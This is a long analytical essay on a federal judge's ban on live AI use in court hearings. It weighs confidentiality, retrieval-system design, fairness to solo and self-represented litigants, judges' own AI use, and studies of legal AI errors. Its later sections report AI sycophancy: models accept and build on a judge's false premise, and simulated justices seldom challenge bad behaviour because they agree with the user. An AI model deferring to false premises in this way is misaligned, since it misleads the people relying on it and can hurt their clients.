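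The argument also doesn't explain why Rosenstengel's rule covers self-represented litigants, who have no licence and owe none of the duties in the Model Rules. A federal statute, section 1654 of Title 28, is a better basis for including them. It lets people conduct their own cases "personally or by counsel". A chatbot is not counsel, and a litigant who relies on one for every answer is arguably not acting personally. But the statute doesn't specify how much help is too much. Live advice from someone without a licence is evidently compatible with an orderly hearing, since English courts generally let a litigant bring a lay helper, known as a McKenzie friend, who may whisper advice during the hearing but has no automatic right to address the judge.

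A more modest version of the licence argument works better. A colleague who passes a misleading note risks her own career, which gives the lawyer who relies on it some protection beyond his own vigilance. An AI system has no career to risk, so all of the professional responsibility falls on the lawyer, which gives him a reason to think before he relies on its output.

### Confidentiality

A supporter of the ban could also cite confidentiality, which the published accounts of Rosenstengel's reasons don't mention. Model Rule 1.6 protects nearly everything a lawyer learns in representing a client. Opinion 512 advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting such information into an AI system that learns from what users enter, and says a standard clause in the lawyer's contract is not enough. A lawyer who types a client's problem into an ordinary chatbot in the middle of a hearing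 has no time to get that consent.

This is a fairly weak reason to ban live AI use in particular. The same danger exists when the lawyer uses AI to prepare at home, which Rosenstengel allows, and a closed system like the one Applewhite described avoids much of it.

Reading aloud creates a different risk, and a closed system may make it worse. Besides the record, a lawyer's own files may include emails from the client and frank notes on the weaknesses of the case. An AI system that searches all of them could put a line from those notes into an answer. Even if the line is accurate, reading it aloud reveals it to the other side. Federal evidence rules can preserve legal privilege after an accidental disclosure, but only if the lawyer took reasonable steps to prevent it, and a lawyer who read out an answer without checking it first would struggle to show that.

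### If the AI never made mistakes

If every statement from the AI system were true and every citation real, the complaint that Applewhite didn't check for accuracy would lose nearly all its force. The warehouse example would not change, because both statements that hurt the worker were true. The risk of reading out a private note would also remain. The licence argument would be as weak as before, because it never depended on errors.

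A harder case is a system that also chooses well, including when to concede and when to qualify. Unikowsky tried something like this in *Automating oral argument*. He had Anthropic's model Claude answer the questions that the justices had asked in a real Supreme Court argument, gave the answers a synthetic voice, and spliced them into the official recording. This is a good way to compare individual answers, but it can't test the exchange, because the justices' follow-up questions responded to the human lawyer, not to Claude.

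If a system reliably chose better than the lawyer, much of the argument from independent judgment would no longer apply, and a client might prefer that his lawyer simply read out its answers. The client would still need some say. Under Model Rule 1.2, the objectives of a case belong to the client, and the lawyer must consult him about how to pursue them. A lawyer can't consult him about a concession he hasn't noticed making. A client could agree in advance to let the system decide. The remaining argument for the ban would then be the court's own interest in questioning a person who understands the position and will answer for it. That interest is real but probably too slight to justify a ban by itself.

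Even with today's imperfect systems, these arguments barely apply to a lawyer who uses AI to find an exhibit, reads it, and answers in his own words. The best reason to ban that use too is that a judge cannot see whether a lawyer has used his phone to find a page number or to get an argument, and if both are banned, she doesn't have to ask.

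## The lawyer's defence of his AI system

When Rosenstengel asked, Applewhite told her that the AI was retrieving information from his case files and that he would be very limited without it. After the order was issued, he told Reuters, according to Raw Story, that the system was closed off from the internet and drew on ten years of his records. He said it made him a better lawyer and helped workers take on companies. EconoTimes reports that he had also mentioned the ten years of records in court, so the judge may have known roughly what kind of tool it was when she told him to argue the case himself.

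The lawyer defends his system partly on grounds of safety. It searched his own papers, which made it much less likely to invent a case than the chatbots that have embarrassed other lawyers. He also argues from fairness, because a lawyer who represents workers usually has less staff and money than the company's lawyers.

His remark about being very limited helps him less. A judge could easily take it as an admission that he didn't know his case. A kinder reading is that he would be slow to find the right page in a long record, which is true of most lawyers. (The disability in the lawsuit was Huffman's, and no report has Applewhite claiming one of his own.)

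His description is ambiguous. The ten years of records could be everything about one worker's dispute, or the files of every client he has had since 2016. "Closed off from the internet" could mean that the system never searches the web for answers, or that no question ever leaves the lawyer's own equipment. EconoTimes calls the system offline, which suggests the second meaning, but a phone app can easily be closed off in the first sense and still send every question to a remote computer.

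### How a closed system finds an answer

The details of Applewhite's system are not public, but closed systems generally work in a similar way. They rely on retrieval, which means finding passages in a set of documents and giving them to a language model to answer from. (A language model is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.)

Before anyone asks a question, the software turns each document into plain text, which for a scanned page means recognising letters in an image. It then splits the text into passages, often a few hundred words long, and notes which page each came from. Neighbouring passages usually overlap a little, so that a sentence at the boundary appears whole in at least one of them.

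The software then indexes the passages. A simple index lists where each word appears. Many systems also index by meaning, using a model that converts each passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Passages about similar things get similar lists, even if their wording differs.

Suppose the judge in the warehouse case asks when the worker first told anyone about his back. The worker's lawyer types the question, and the software converts it into a list of numbers too. It then compares the question with every passage, commonly by treating each list as an arrow and taking the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and near 0 if the texts have little in common. A supervisor's testimony that the worker "mentioned his spine was bothering him" might score 0.8, and a page from a hoist catalogue might score 0.2.

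The software passes the best matches, perhaps ten of them, to a language model with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages. The model writes a paragraph, usually with page references. More elaborate systems let the model search again if the first results seem inadequate.

Until that last step, the software is a search engine, and it could simply show the lawyer the ten passages. In the last step, it writes a new paragraph that appears nowhere in the record. So when Applewhite spoke of retrieval and Rosenstengel of arguments generated by AI, both could have been describing the same system accurately.

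### What the closed design fixes

Retrieval reduces the risk of invented cases. A general chatbot without documents to search answers from its training data and may produce a case name that only sounds real. For this reason, a speaker at ABA Techshow, quoted in the ABA Journal, recommended paid tools that draw on limited datasets. A lawyer could, for instance, load the Texas statutes into the tool's library and tell it to use those.

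The protection is incomplete, because the language model can still draw on its training when the files don't contain an answer. IPM Newsroom's *In court, hallucinations can overshadow A.I.’s promise*, an Illinois public radio report, goes too far in suggesting that tools built for lawyers would stop hallucinations altogether. Closing a system off can even create a legal problem. If the lawyer's files include a brief from 2018, the system may repeat a case from that brief with no way to check whether a higher court has since overruled it.

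A closed system can also protect client data, depending on which meaning of "closed" applies. If everything runs on the lawyer's own equipment, no outside company sees the questions or the files. If the system sends them to a provider's computers, their confidentiality depends on what that provider has agreed to do with them, even if the system never retrieves a web page.

### What it leaves

A system can miss the passage that matters. If the warehouse record fills 4,000 passages and the software picks ten, the language model writes its answer from a quarter of one percent of the record. The answer will probably be worded just as confidently whether or not those ten passages include the best evidence. If the software couldn't read a doctor's handwritten note, the search will never find it.

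Questions about what did not happen are especially hard to answer with a quick search. If the judge asks whether the worker ever complained before March, the software will return the passages most similar to a complaint, whatever their dates. Even if none of the ten passages it returns contains an earlier complaint, there could still be one among the other 3,990. A person who has read the whole file, or a more thorough system that goes through every passage, can answer with some confidence.

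The software also has to keep each client's records separate. A lawyer who has represented workers for a decade may have thirty files with a doctor's note about lifting. Unless the system limits its search to one case, an accurate quotation could come from another client's doctor.

Even the right passage can mislead a language model if the software cuts it in the wrong place. Imagine that the company's lawyer asked the worker in his deposition, "You never asked for a hoist, did you?", and he replied, "No. Not in writing. I asked Dave." If the software cut the passage after "No", the model would receive what looks like a plain denial. If the passage included the full answer, the model might interpret it correctly, as modern models usually handle short, complete exchanges well. The lawyer who took part in the deposition would remember the worker saying he had asked Dave.

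A closed design also doesn't do much to show that an argument is good. A system that has found all the right pages can still choose the weaker of two arguments from them, or concede too much. Rosenstengel complained that the lawyer seemed not to judge what he was reading out, and the closed design is a weaker answer to that than to a charge of using made-up cases. It would answer that charge well, but she never made it.

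### One lawyer against several

His fairness argument applies however the system is designed. A large firm can send several lawyers to a hearing. While one speaks, the others can look up exhibits and pass notes, which Rosenstengel's rule allows. A lone practitioner who is asked a question has to stop and search for the answer himself. Lawyers for workers often earn a fee only if they win, so they may never recover the cost of bringing another person.

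The wording of the rule may widen the gap. At a hearing, it bars a lawyer from using AI "when presenting an argument". Read literally, that would let a second lawyer at the same table put the judge's question to an AI system and pass the answer to the colleague who is arguing. A lone practitioner has no colleague to do this, though Rosenstengel would presumably not tolerate it for long.

Small firms have adopted AI quickly. In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, as the ABA Journal reported, 18% of lawyers practising alone used AI, compared with 46% in firms of 100 or more. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) cites a newer survey by the legal software company Clio, in which 71% of solo practitioners, 75% of small firms and 86% of mid-sized firms used it. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) also found high use in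 small firms, in a survey of more than 700 lawyers.

These surveys asked different people different questions, and Clio sells software to the firms it surveys, so the exact growth is uncertain. I also wouldn't treat them as evidence about live AI use.

Lawyers mostly report routine uses of AI. In a survey by 8am, another legal software company, they mainly used it to draft correspondence, do general research and brainstorm, according to Above the Law's *Lessons From The ABA's Second Report* (2025), whose author works for 8am.

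Applewhite's closed system may be unusual for a solo practitioner. Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* reports that most solo and small firms rely on general consumer tools. An exception for closed systems would therefore exclude many of them until they bought one. An American Bar Association task force has warned of a split between technology "haves" and "have-nots". LawNext (2025), a legal technology news site, lists the causes as licence fees, infrastructure and a shortage of skilled staff.

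Well-funded lawyers could also bring better AI into the courtroom, which weakens the fairness argument. Neal Katyal, who argued the challenge to global tariffs at the Supreme Court, said he had prepared with a custom AI system trained on 25 years of the court's papers. He said it predicted the justices' questions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Katyal's Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback*. Rosenstengel's ban doesn't cover such preparation, but lifting it would let a full legal team use a system like his in court. Even so, a lawyer working alone would probably gain more from live AI use, because a team already has someone to find exhibits.

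A supporter of the ban can point out that a colleague who passes notes owes duties to the client and the court, but those duties don't help a lawyer who has no colleague. A more practical reply is that he could bring a paralegal, who costs less than a second lawyer.

The best reply to this defence is that a lawyer can prepare beforehand. Before a motion hearing, both sides have usually cited the important pages in their briefs. A lawyer can turn those citations into a short timeline, with a page number beside each disputed fact. AI can draft the timeline, and the lawyer can then check every entry. In the warehouse case, the lawyer could look up when the worker first mentioned his back, probably faster than typing the question. If the judge asks about something obscure, the lawyer can offer to send the page reference after the hearing.

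Lone practitioners have little time to prepare, but loading files into an AI system and testing it before a hearing also takes time. A lawyer could spend some of that time making a timeline instead.

The lawyer's point about AI helping workers is strongest outside the courtroom. A lawyer who can summarise a deposition in minutes can take on more clients, including some who would otherwise have no lawyer, and the ban still allows this. Using AI live in court helps much less, and mostly at hearings where the judge asks for an unexpected detail.

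### People without lawyers

The fairness argument is stronger for self-represented litigants than for Applewhite. They have no colleague to pass them notes and no legal training, and many did not choose to go without a lawyer. IPM Newsroom cites a Legal Services Corporation finding that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affect them. Courts appoint lawyers for criminal defendants who can't afford one, but generally not for people in civil cases.

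Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the self-represented share of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, rose from a long-run average of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They also ran an AI detector on a sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship could explain it at least as well, and questions whether AI detectors are reliable on legal text. It also criticises treating these litigants as a burden on the courts when they are using the one resource they can afford. For Rosenstengel's ban, the cause matters less than the result, which is that more people are representing themselves in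 federal court, a fair number of them probably with help from a chatbot.

It is much less clear that the help wins cases. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared self-represented litigants' complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with those that didn't. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints cited more law, so they may have looked more professional without being any stronger. The higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI hurt anyone's case, since people whose claims are too weak for a lawyer to take may be more likely to use a chatbot.

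Self-represented plaintiffs fared poorly before chatbots, too, losing 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Some have since won with AI's help, but Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* notes that no database tracks how many.

All of this evidence concerns written documents, which the ban doesn't restrict. Many of these cases also end before anyone has to speak. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports Cohen-Sasson's finding that 47.8% of the AI-flagged suits ended before the defendant answered the complaint. Prisoners, who bring many of the self-represented cases in southern Illinois, can't normally carry a phone into court anyway. The ban therefore probably affects few self-represented people, but it could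 affect them a great deal.

Someone who filed an AI-written complaint may be unable to explain it at a hearing. Cohen-Sasson found that the flagged complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers, who are also the least likely to know what happens in a courtroom. If the person can't use a chatbot, the judge at least finds out what they understand and can ask simpler questions. Judges already read self-represented litigants' filings generously, and a patient judge can treat their spoken arguments in a similar way.

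That works less well at trial, where the judge has to stay neutral while the other side's lawyer objects to the litigant's questions. If the lawyer says "hearsay", a litigant who doesn't know the word has a few seconds to respond. A chatbot could explain that hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it says, and could suggest asking the witness what she saw instead of what her supervisor told her. Even a litigant who learned the word while preparing can't know in advance which questions will draw the objection.

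## Views that would allow more AI in court

Someone who thinks Rosenstengel's ban goes too far can take one of two positions. The more cautious one is that courts should let people use AI and hold them responsible for whatever they say with its help. The bolder one is that courts should let an AI system answer the judge directly. It is easy to accept the first and reject the second, because only the first keeps a person checking each answer before the court hears it.

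### Holding the person responsible

The Illinois state courts take roughly the cautious position. Their Supreme Court announced an AI policy in December 2024, after a task force of judges, lawyers and court staff studied the subject that year. The policy took effect on 1 January 2025. According to Illinois Courts' *Illinois Supreme Court Announces Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), AI use by litigants, lawyers, judges and their staff "may be expected, should not be discouraged, and is authorized" if it meets legal and ethical standards. The policy also says that courts should not require people to disclose AI use in a pleading, as quoted in 2Civility's *Illinois Supreme Court Releases Policy on AI in State Courts*.

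Chief Justice Mary Jane Theis said of AI that "our current rules are sufficient to govern its use", although the court would keep reassessing them. A policy that relies on lawyers' existing duties doesn't depend much on a definition of AI, so judges rarely have to decide whether a search engine with an AI summary counts as AI.

Applewhite might have violated the Illinois policy too. It requires users to understand the particular tool they are using, and his testing the night before would help him meet that requirement. But it also calls for users to review AI-generated content thoroughly before submitting it "in any court proceeding". This probably refers to documents, since the policy mentions a person's "final work product", but a spoken answer could plausibly count. If Rosenstengel was right that Applewhite read out answers without assessing them, he didn't meet the review requirement.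 The two approaches differ on a more careful lawyer who gets an answer from an AI system, looks at the page it cites and then replies in his own words, which Illinois would allow and Rosenstengel forbids.

The Illinois approach is hard to enforce. An opponent can expose an invented case in a brief, but a careless concession at a hearing is hard to spot, and Rule 11 barely applies to it. A ban is easier to police, because a judge can see a lawyer typing but not whether he has thought about the chatbot's answer. Also, by the time a lawyer is held responsible, the client may already have lost the case.

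### Teaching judges about AI

Some judges would put more effort into education than bans. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) describes how Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge, has tried to fill gaps in her colleagues' training. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, also opposes outright bans and wants judges to test AI deliberately and learn its limits.

*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes that the federal courts set up a secure site where judges can put the same question to several leading models and compare the answers. The site would use only public records at first. Stanford University, where Ho and Martin both work, has a similar site for nearly 40,000 students and staff and pays tens of thousands of dollars a month for the models.

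Ho and Martin reason that litigants will use AI whether or not judges do. Judges will then have to rule on disputes about what an AI system did, such as which search terms it chose when reviewing a large set of documents. A judge who has never used such a system may not know what to ask.

This is a good argument against keeping judges away from AI, which is what Ho and Martin mainly had in mind. It is a weaker argument against Rosenstengel's rule, because a judge could experiment with AI herself and still want lawyers not to use it in her courtroom. Training might change how she responds when they do, though. A judge who knows how retrieval works could have asked Applewhite to read out the passage his answer came from, to find out quickly whether he had looked at it.

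### How federal judges use AI

Lawyers might accept a ban more easily if judges followed it too. The best evidence on judges' own use of AI is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by researchers at Northwestern University. The researchers randomly chose 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges they had listed, taking about 29% of each group (bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges), and emailed them a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025.

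Of the 502 judges, 112 replied, so the overall figures have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That margin doesn't account for the possibility that judges with strong feelings about AI were more likely to reply.

Of the judges who replied, 61.6% said they had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. LawNext based its headline, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), on the first figure. But 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work" in answer to a later question about what they used AI for, including fifteen who had earlier reported using a tool. If the later answer is correct for all fifteen, the share of users drops to about 48%, so "roughly half" is safer than "a majority".

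Rosenstengel is a district judge, and district judges seem to use AI less than the other judges surveyed. Of the district judges, 46.5% had never used any of the listed tools at work, though only 43 replied.

Judges used AI most often for legal research (30%), followed by searching or asking questions about documents (15.5%). Only 1.8% said they used it to make decisions. A third permitted their staff to use AI, while 20.4% formally prohibited it and 24.1% had no official policy. Asked about AI in the courts, 44% were optimistic and 42% were worried, a difference within the margin of error.

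The survey gives some support to the case for training. Of the judges surveyed, 45.5% said that, as far as they knew, court administrators had not offered them any. Most of those who were offered training attended.

Some of the written comments raise issues similar to the one disputed in *Huffman*. One optimistic judge said that "pinpointing instances of specific testimony in a closed universe environment" saved a great deal of time. Applewhite made a similar claim about his own system. Another judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified.

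### Is there a double standard?

The survey didn't measure how often judges consult AI during hearings, but at least one judge has. Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, told an American Bar Association conference on 12 March 2026 that he had recently used an AI tool mid-hearing to research a question that came up. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) quotes him calling himself "a little bit of a power user". A lawyer who can't do the same before Rosenstengel might well find that unfair.

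Judges and advocates do different enough jobs to justify some difference in the rules. A judge who gets a doubtful answer from an AI system can ask the lawyers about it and can usually wait a week before ruling. An advocate has to reply on the spot, and his concessions can bind his client.

At trial the difference is smaller, because judges often have to rule on objections within seconds. A judge's mistake can also do more harm than a lawyer's, because it may become the ruling. The other side can contradict a lawyer's bad answer, but if a judge doesn't mention that she has consulted an AI system, nobody gets the chance to correct what it told her. A judge who researches a point during a hearing should at least tell both sides what she found.

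Judges do not generally reserve AI for themselves, either. Julien Neals, a federal district judge in New Jersey, bans generative AI in his chambers for legal research and drafting opinions. In July 2025 he withdrew a decision in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of other cases. He later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT against chambers policy, which he had until then given to staff only orally.

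Neals is therefore stricter with his own staff than Rosenstengel is with lawyers, who can still use AI to draft briefs in her cases. His experience also shows that a ban can fail when nobody is watching. A courtroom ban is easier to enforce, at least at in-person hearings, where others can see what lawyers are doing.

The charge of a double standard is hard to support against Rosenstengel, because nobody has reported that she uses AI on the bench. It would be stronger against a judge who searched the record with AI during a hearing but barred lawyers from doing the same. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge, keeps an AI model open on her computer throughout the day to search case records, according to the R Street Institute. If a judge did that on the bench under a rule like Rosenstengel's, she could find testimony in seconds and question a lawyer about it while he was still paging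 through the record.

### Letting AI argue the case

The bolder position, that courts should let AI systems argue cases, would fail the Illinois policy's main test because nobody would review the system's answers before the court heard them. Its best-known supporter is Unikowsky, who concluded in a July 2025 essay that "a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate" and that courts should permit such advocates willingly. A lawyer could sit to one side while the AI system argued, or argue in person while the system spoke into his ear.

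His experiment used *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had argued in October 2024 and won. His clients were unemployed workers in Alabama who wanted to sue over delays to their benefits. The issue was whether the state could make them finish its appeals process first. He gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs, the main precedents and a few tips on arguing before the Supreme Court, and asked it to answer the justices' questions. He left out a couple of questions that no longer made sense after Claude's answers, and he tidied the transcript and audio.

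The answers impressed him as clear and responsive, and some contained arguments he hadn't thought of, though Claude occasionally missed the point of a question. He also tried a silly question of his own, asking for three ways the Twenty-First Amendment helped the workers. That amendment ended Prohibition and has nothing to do with unemployment benefits, so Claude resisted at first. When he insisted, it produced three fluent paragraphs that he doubted he could have improved on in six hours.

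He concluded from this that an AI system far better than people at hard legal questions should also be better at easy ones, just as a computer that beats people at multiplying 100-digit numbers also beats them at 2-digit numbers. He was also fairly relaxed about hallucinations, because an advocate at oral argument is supposed to stay within the briefs and the record, and an AI system given those documents is unlikely to invent anything.

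One case can't establish all this. Unikowsky chose the case, edited the result and graded it himself. The questions he dropped matter more than their number suggests, because they were the ones where Claude's conversation had diverged from the real one. The Court had also published both the transcript and its decision before his test, so Claude may have seen them in training. The Court decided *Williams* on a question of law. Unikowsky noted that AI reports accurately from documents "especially if the documents aren't that voluminous", but a factual dispute about several years of events at work can easily produce thousands of pages.

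Supreme Court justices have noticed Unikowsky's work. When he argued an arbitration case in March 2026, Justice Samuel Alito jokingly asked him about having Claude decide it, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) recounts. Justice Elena Kagan has said that Claude did an "exceptional job" on a hard question about the Confrontation Clause, which lets criminal defendants face the witnesses against them. She added that "I kind of think I'm better than Claude". Ho and Martin present her praise as a comment on the *Williams* test, but that case didn't involve the clause. She was more likely referring to a separate post by Unikowsky about the clause, which Above the Law lists beneath its article on her remarks.

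### Tests with newer models

Ho and Martin repeated the experiment in 2026 with a newer model and a different case, *TikTok v. Garland*, which a federal appeals court in Washington had heard in 2024. One question for the government was why an older precedent on Americans' right to receive foreign speech didn't control the case. The model's first answer included arguments that the government's lawyer had reached only after a judge kept pressing him. This is good evidence for Unikowsky's view, since a judge with that answer could have moved on sooner.

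The model did much worse on a question that misdescribed what the Supreme Court had held in an earlier national security case. It accepted the false description and reasoned from it. A lawyer who knew the case would have politely corrected the judge, which by human standards is one of the easier things an advocate has to do. The comparison with multiplication therefore doesn't hold, because the tasks that are hard for a person can be quite different from those that are hard for an AI system.

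Judges sometimes misremember cases, and a lawyer who reads out an answer built on the judge's mistake reinforces it, possibly at his own client's expense. But Ho and Martin give only one example, so it is unclear how often this happens.

Research at Princeton found a similar weakness in AI systems that play the judge. In *Facts & Fictions*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help lawyers rehearse for the Supreme Court. They gave a model the facts, the legal question and the transcript so far, then had it generate a particular justice's next remark. Human evaluators, including law students, often found these remarks as compelling as real ones, but the questions were less varied than those the justices asked and almost never hypothetical.

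*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), the paper behind the post, also tested whether the simulated justices would object to bad behaviour. In one test, the researchers prompted a model to write a lawyer's remark that would provoke the justice who had just spoken. In another, the lawyer switched to the opponent's side mid-argument. The simulated justices called out either kind of behaviour less than 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues blame sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with the user, which training on people's preferences encourages.

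Judges need to challenge lawyers, and lawyers sometimes need to contradict judges, so sycophancy is a problem in both roles. The Princeton tests included older models such as GPT-4o, and today's best models may well do better. A fairly easy way to check would be to plant false premises in a hundred questions and count how many the model corrects.

### Who answers for the AI's answer

Another objection, from a reader who commented on Unikowsky's essay, is that if an AI system can answer so well from the briefs and the record, the judge might as well question it directly and skip the hearing. Unikowsky could reply that an AI system at a hearing speaks for one side, and that the court can hold that side to what it says. But this makes it more important that somebody on that side understands the answers. He suggests that nervous judges could require a human lawyer to attend alongside the computer.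 That would help if the lawyer listened closely and interrupted when an answer was wrong.

He also thinks there is little to lose, because oral argument rarely changes who wins an appeal. If so, better oral argument would rarely change it either, and AI advocates would bring only a small benefit. He says the lawyers' saying that you can't win your case at oral argument but you can lose it makes no sense to him. Concessions could explain the saying, because a good answer mostly repeats the brief, while a bad one can give away something the lawyer had protected in the brief.

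Unikowsky's argument from autonomy is more interesting. American law lets people choose how to present their case, even if they choose badly, and criminal defendants have a constitutional right to represent themselves. But the law doesn't normally let people choose someone without a law licence to argue for them. The argument works best if the AI's words count as the litigant's own, which is easier to accept when the litigant has read them first.

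### Candour and consent in earlier attempts

Courts have had little fair chance to consider these ideas, because most of the people who tried them didn't openly ask permission. DoNotPay, the company behind the 2023 traffic court plan, also offered $1 million to anyone with a Supreme Court case who would wear earbuds and repeat what its AI system said. Nothing came of the offer, and the Court doesn't allow electronic devices in its courtroom anyway.

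DoNotPay had apparently found a willing defendant for traffic court but did not intend to tell the judge. Its founder, Joshua Browder, reportedly relied on some courts allowing hearing aids that can connect to a phone. This might have satisfied the letter of the rules, but the judge would have been questioning a defendant without knowing where the answers came from.

Even the defendant's consent would have meant less than it seemed, since someone who agrees to rely on a tool because of untested claims hasn't really understood the risk. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, later accused DoNotPay of promoting a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Browder dropped the plan before any hearing, so no one knows how a judge would have ruled on an honest request.

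Jerome Dewald did ask the New York appeals court for permission in 2025, but not for permission to use an AI-generated speaker. One of the judges told him "I don't appreciate being misled" (Collazo, 2025, *New York City Court Halts Hearing After Man Uses AI Avatar*). Dewald told the Associated Press that he had hoped an avatar would avoid his usual mumbling, and that he had wanted one that looked like him but couldn't make it in time. He apologised to the court afterwards.

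His reasons were sympathetic, and Unikowsky thought he meant well. But the court had agreed to less than it got. The same was true of Rosenstengel when she allowed Applewhite his first pause, although he at least admitted using AI when she asked. A judge in that position will probably react to the surprise as much as to the technology, so neither hearing is a good guide to how courts would respond to an open request.

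Unikowsky's most modest proposal is a pilot rule in which a court would let only self-represented litigants use AI as they like at oral argument. To guard against hallucinations, the court could make them use a prompt that tells the AI to cite only cases from the briefs. The AI use wouldn't surprise anyone in the room, and researchers could finally see how an AI system performs when a judge reacts to its answers. The prompt wouldn't prevent a harmful concession, so the court should probably also give litigants a day or two to withdraw one.

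Rosenstengel's ban covers self-represented litigants, so she would have to change her guidelines to run such a pilot. But her colleagues might be able to start one without her agreement. If a majority of the district's judges adopted the pilot as a local rule, it would override her ban in her own courtroom, because Rule 83 requires a judge's practices to be consistent with the local rules.

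## Whether AI answers can be checked during a hearing

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that a lawyer should check an AI system's answer before giving it to a judge. The Illinois state courts rely on that duty, and Rosenstengel banned live AI use after seeing no sign that Applewhite had met it. A ban is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy if a lawyer can check an answer in the half minute or so that a judge will wait, but if he can't, holding him responsible afterwards does little for his client. How much he can check depends a lot on the kind of error in the answer.

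### Three kinds of error

An AI system can invent a source, such as a case that no court decided, or misdescribe a real one. It can also miss a relevant passage even when every statement in its answer is true.

Suppose the judge in the warehouse case asks whether the worker ever requested a hoist. If the system cites an email that nobody sent, it has invented a source. If it cites the worker's deposition as saying he never asked, when he testified that he had asked Dave in person, it has misdescribed a real source. If it correctly reports that he made no written request but leaves out the conversation with Dave, it has missed a passage.

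An invented source is the quickest error to catch. If the system links each reference to a page, the lawyer can tap the link and see within seconds whether the page exists. An unfamiliar court decision might take a minute, because he would have to look it up outside his own files.

Anyone checking an AI answer has to read the source to catch a misdescription. A page of deposition transcript takes roughly a minute to read at an ordinary speed, and they may also need to read the pages on either side.

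If an AI tool misses a passage, its answer has no link to that passage to tap on. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, argues that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. If the warehouse record has 4,000 passages and each takes a minute to read, rereading it would take about 67 hours.

These times are rough estimates. Williams found that existing research on legal AI measures how often particular tools fail, but not how likely anyone is to notice the failures.

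Applewhite's pauses lasted 20 to 30 seconds, including the time he spent typing the question and waiting for the answer. If ten seconds were left, he could have read about 40 words, enough to confirm that a page exists and perhaps to compare a short quotation with the original, but not to read the surrounding text.

A lawyer who knows the case well can check the answer much faster from memory. He may notice immediately that it leaves out Dave. But this only works if he already knows most of what he asked the system to find, so the lawyers who need the system most are the least able to check it.

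During a hearing, the opposing lawyer will usually correct a false statement that hurts her client, but she has little reason to correct one that helps. The errors most likely to go uncorrected are therefore those that hurt the side that made them.

### Tests on a fixed set of documents

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, ran the test closest to what Applewhite described. In February 2025, it compared tools from four vendors with a control group of lawyers on tasks based on work at large American firms (LawNext, *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study*, 2025). One task was to answer questions about court transcripts, some of them badly scanned.

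The tools did better than the lawyers. Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025) reports that the tool scored 77.8% on transcripts, compared with an average of 65.4% for all the tools and 53.7% for the lawyers. On questions about other legal documents, Harvey Assistant scored 94.8% and the lawyers scored 70.1%. It answered in under a minute. Scores varied a good deal between products. Vals AI's *Vincent AI* (2025) reports that Vincent AI scored 64.8% on transcripts and 72.7% on documents.

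Answers could lose marks for being incomplete as well as for being false, so a score of 77.8% doesn't mean that 22% of the answers were false. The comparison with lawyers is also imperfect, because those lawyers were presumably reading the documents for the first time, while a lawyer at a hearing may have taken the deposition himself. Still, the results are fairly good evidence for Applewhite's claim that such a system can help, and the products tested are nearly two years old.

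In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, University of Luxembourg researchers Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined which errors AI systems made on 317 questions about two fixed texts, the European Union's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. They built eight systems by combining two search methods with four language models. For each question, the search step picked ten passages, which contained between 65% and 91% of the facts needed for a correct answer, depending on the system. Most of the models' wrong claims came from misreading passages that were relevant to the question.

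In a follow-up, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) counted the answers that contained at least one unsupported claim. GPT-5 with a plain keyword search did best overall, with unsupported claims in 8.3% of answers on the civil code and 20.1% on the data protection law. The worst systems had unsupported claims in nearly half their answers. On 142 further questions written by a legal expert, the GPT-5 system's rates rose to 33.8% and 22.5%.

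Most of the flawed answers contained only one bad claim, which makes the error harder for a lawyer to find. The GPT-5 system's answers on data protection contained about 18 claims on average. A lawyer who spent ten seconds on each would need three minutes to check them all.

Some of the expert's questions were also built on a false assumption, like the question an AI system got wrong in Ho and Martin's test about TikTok. On 26 such questions about data protection, the two systems using GPT-5 made an unsupported claim in 23% and 31% of their answers.

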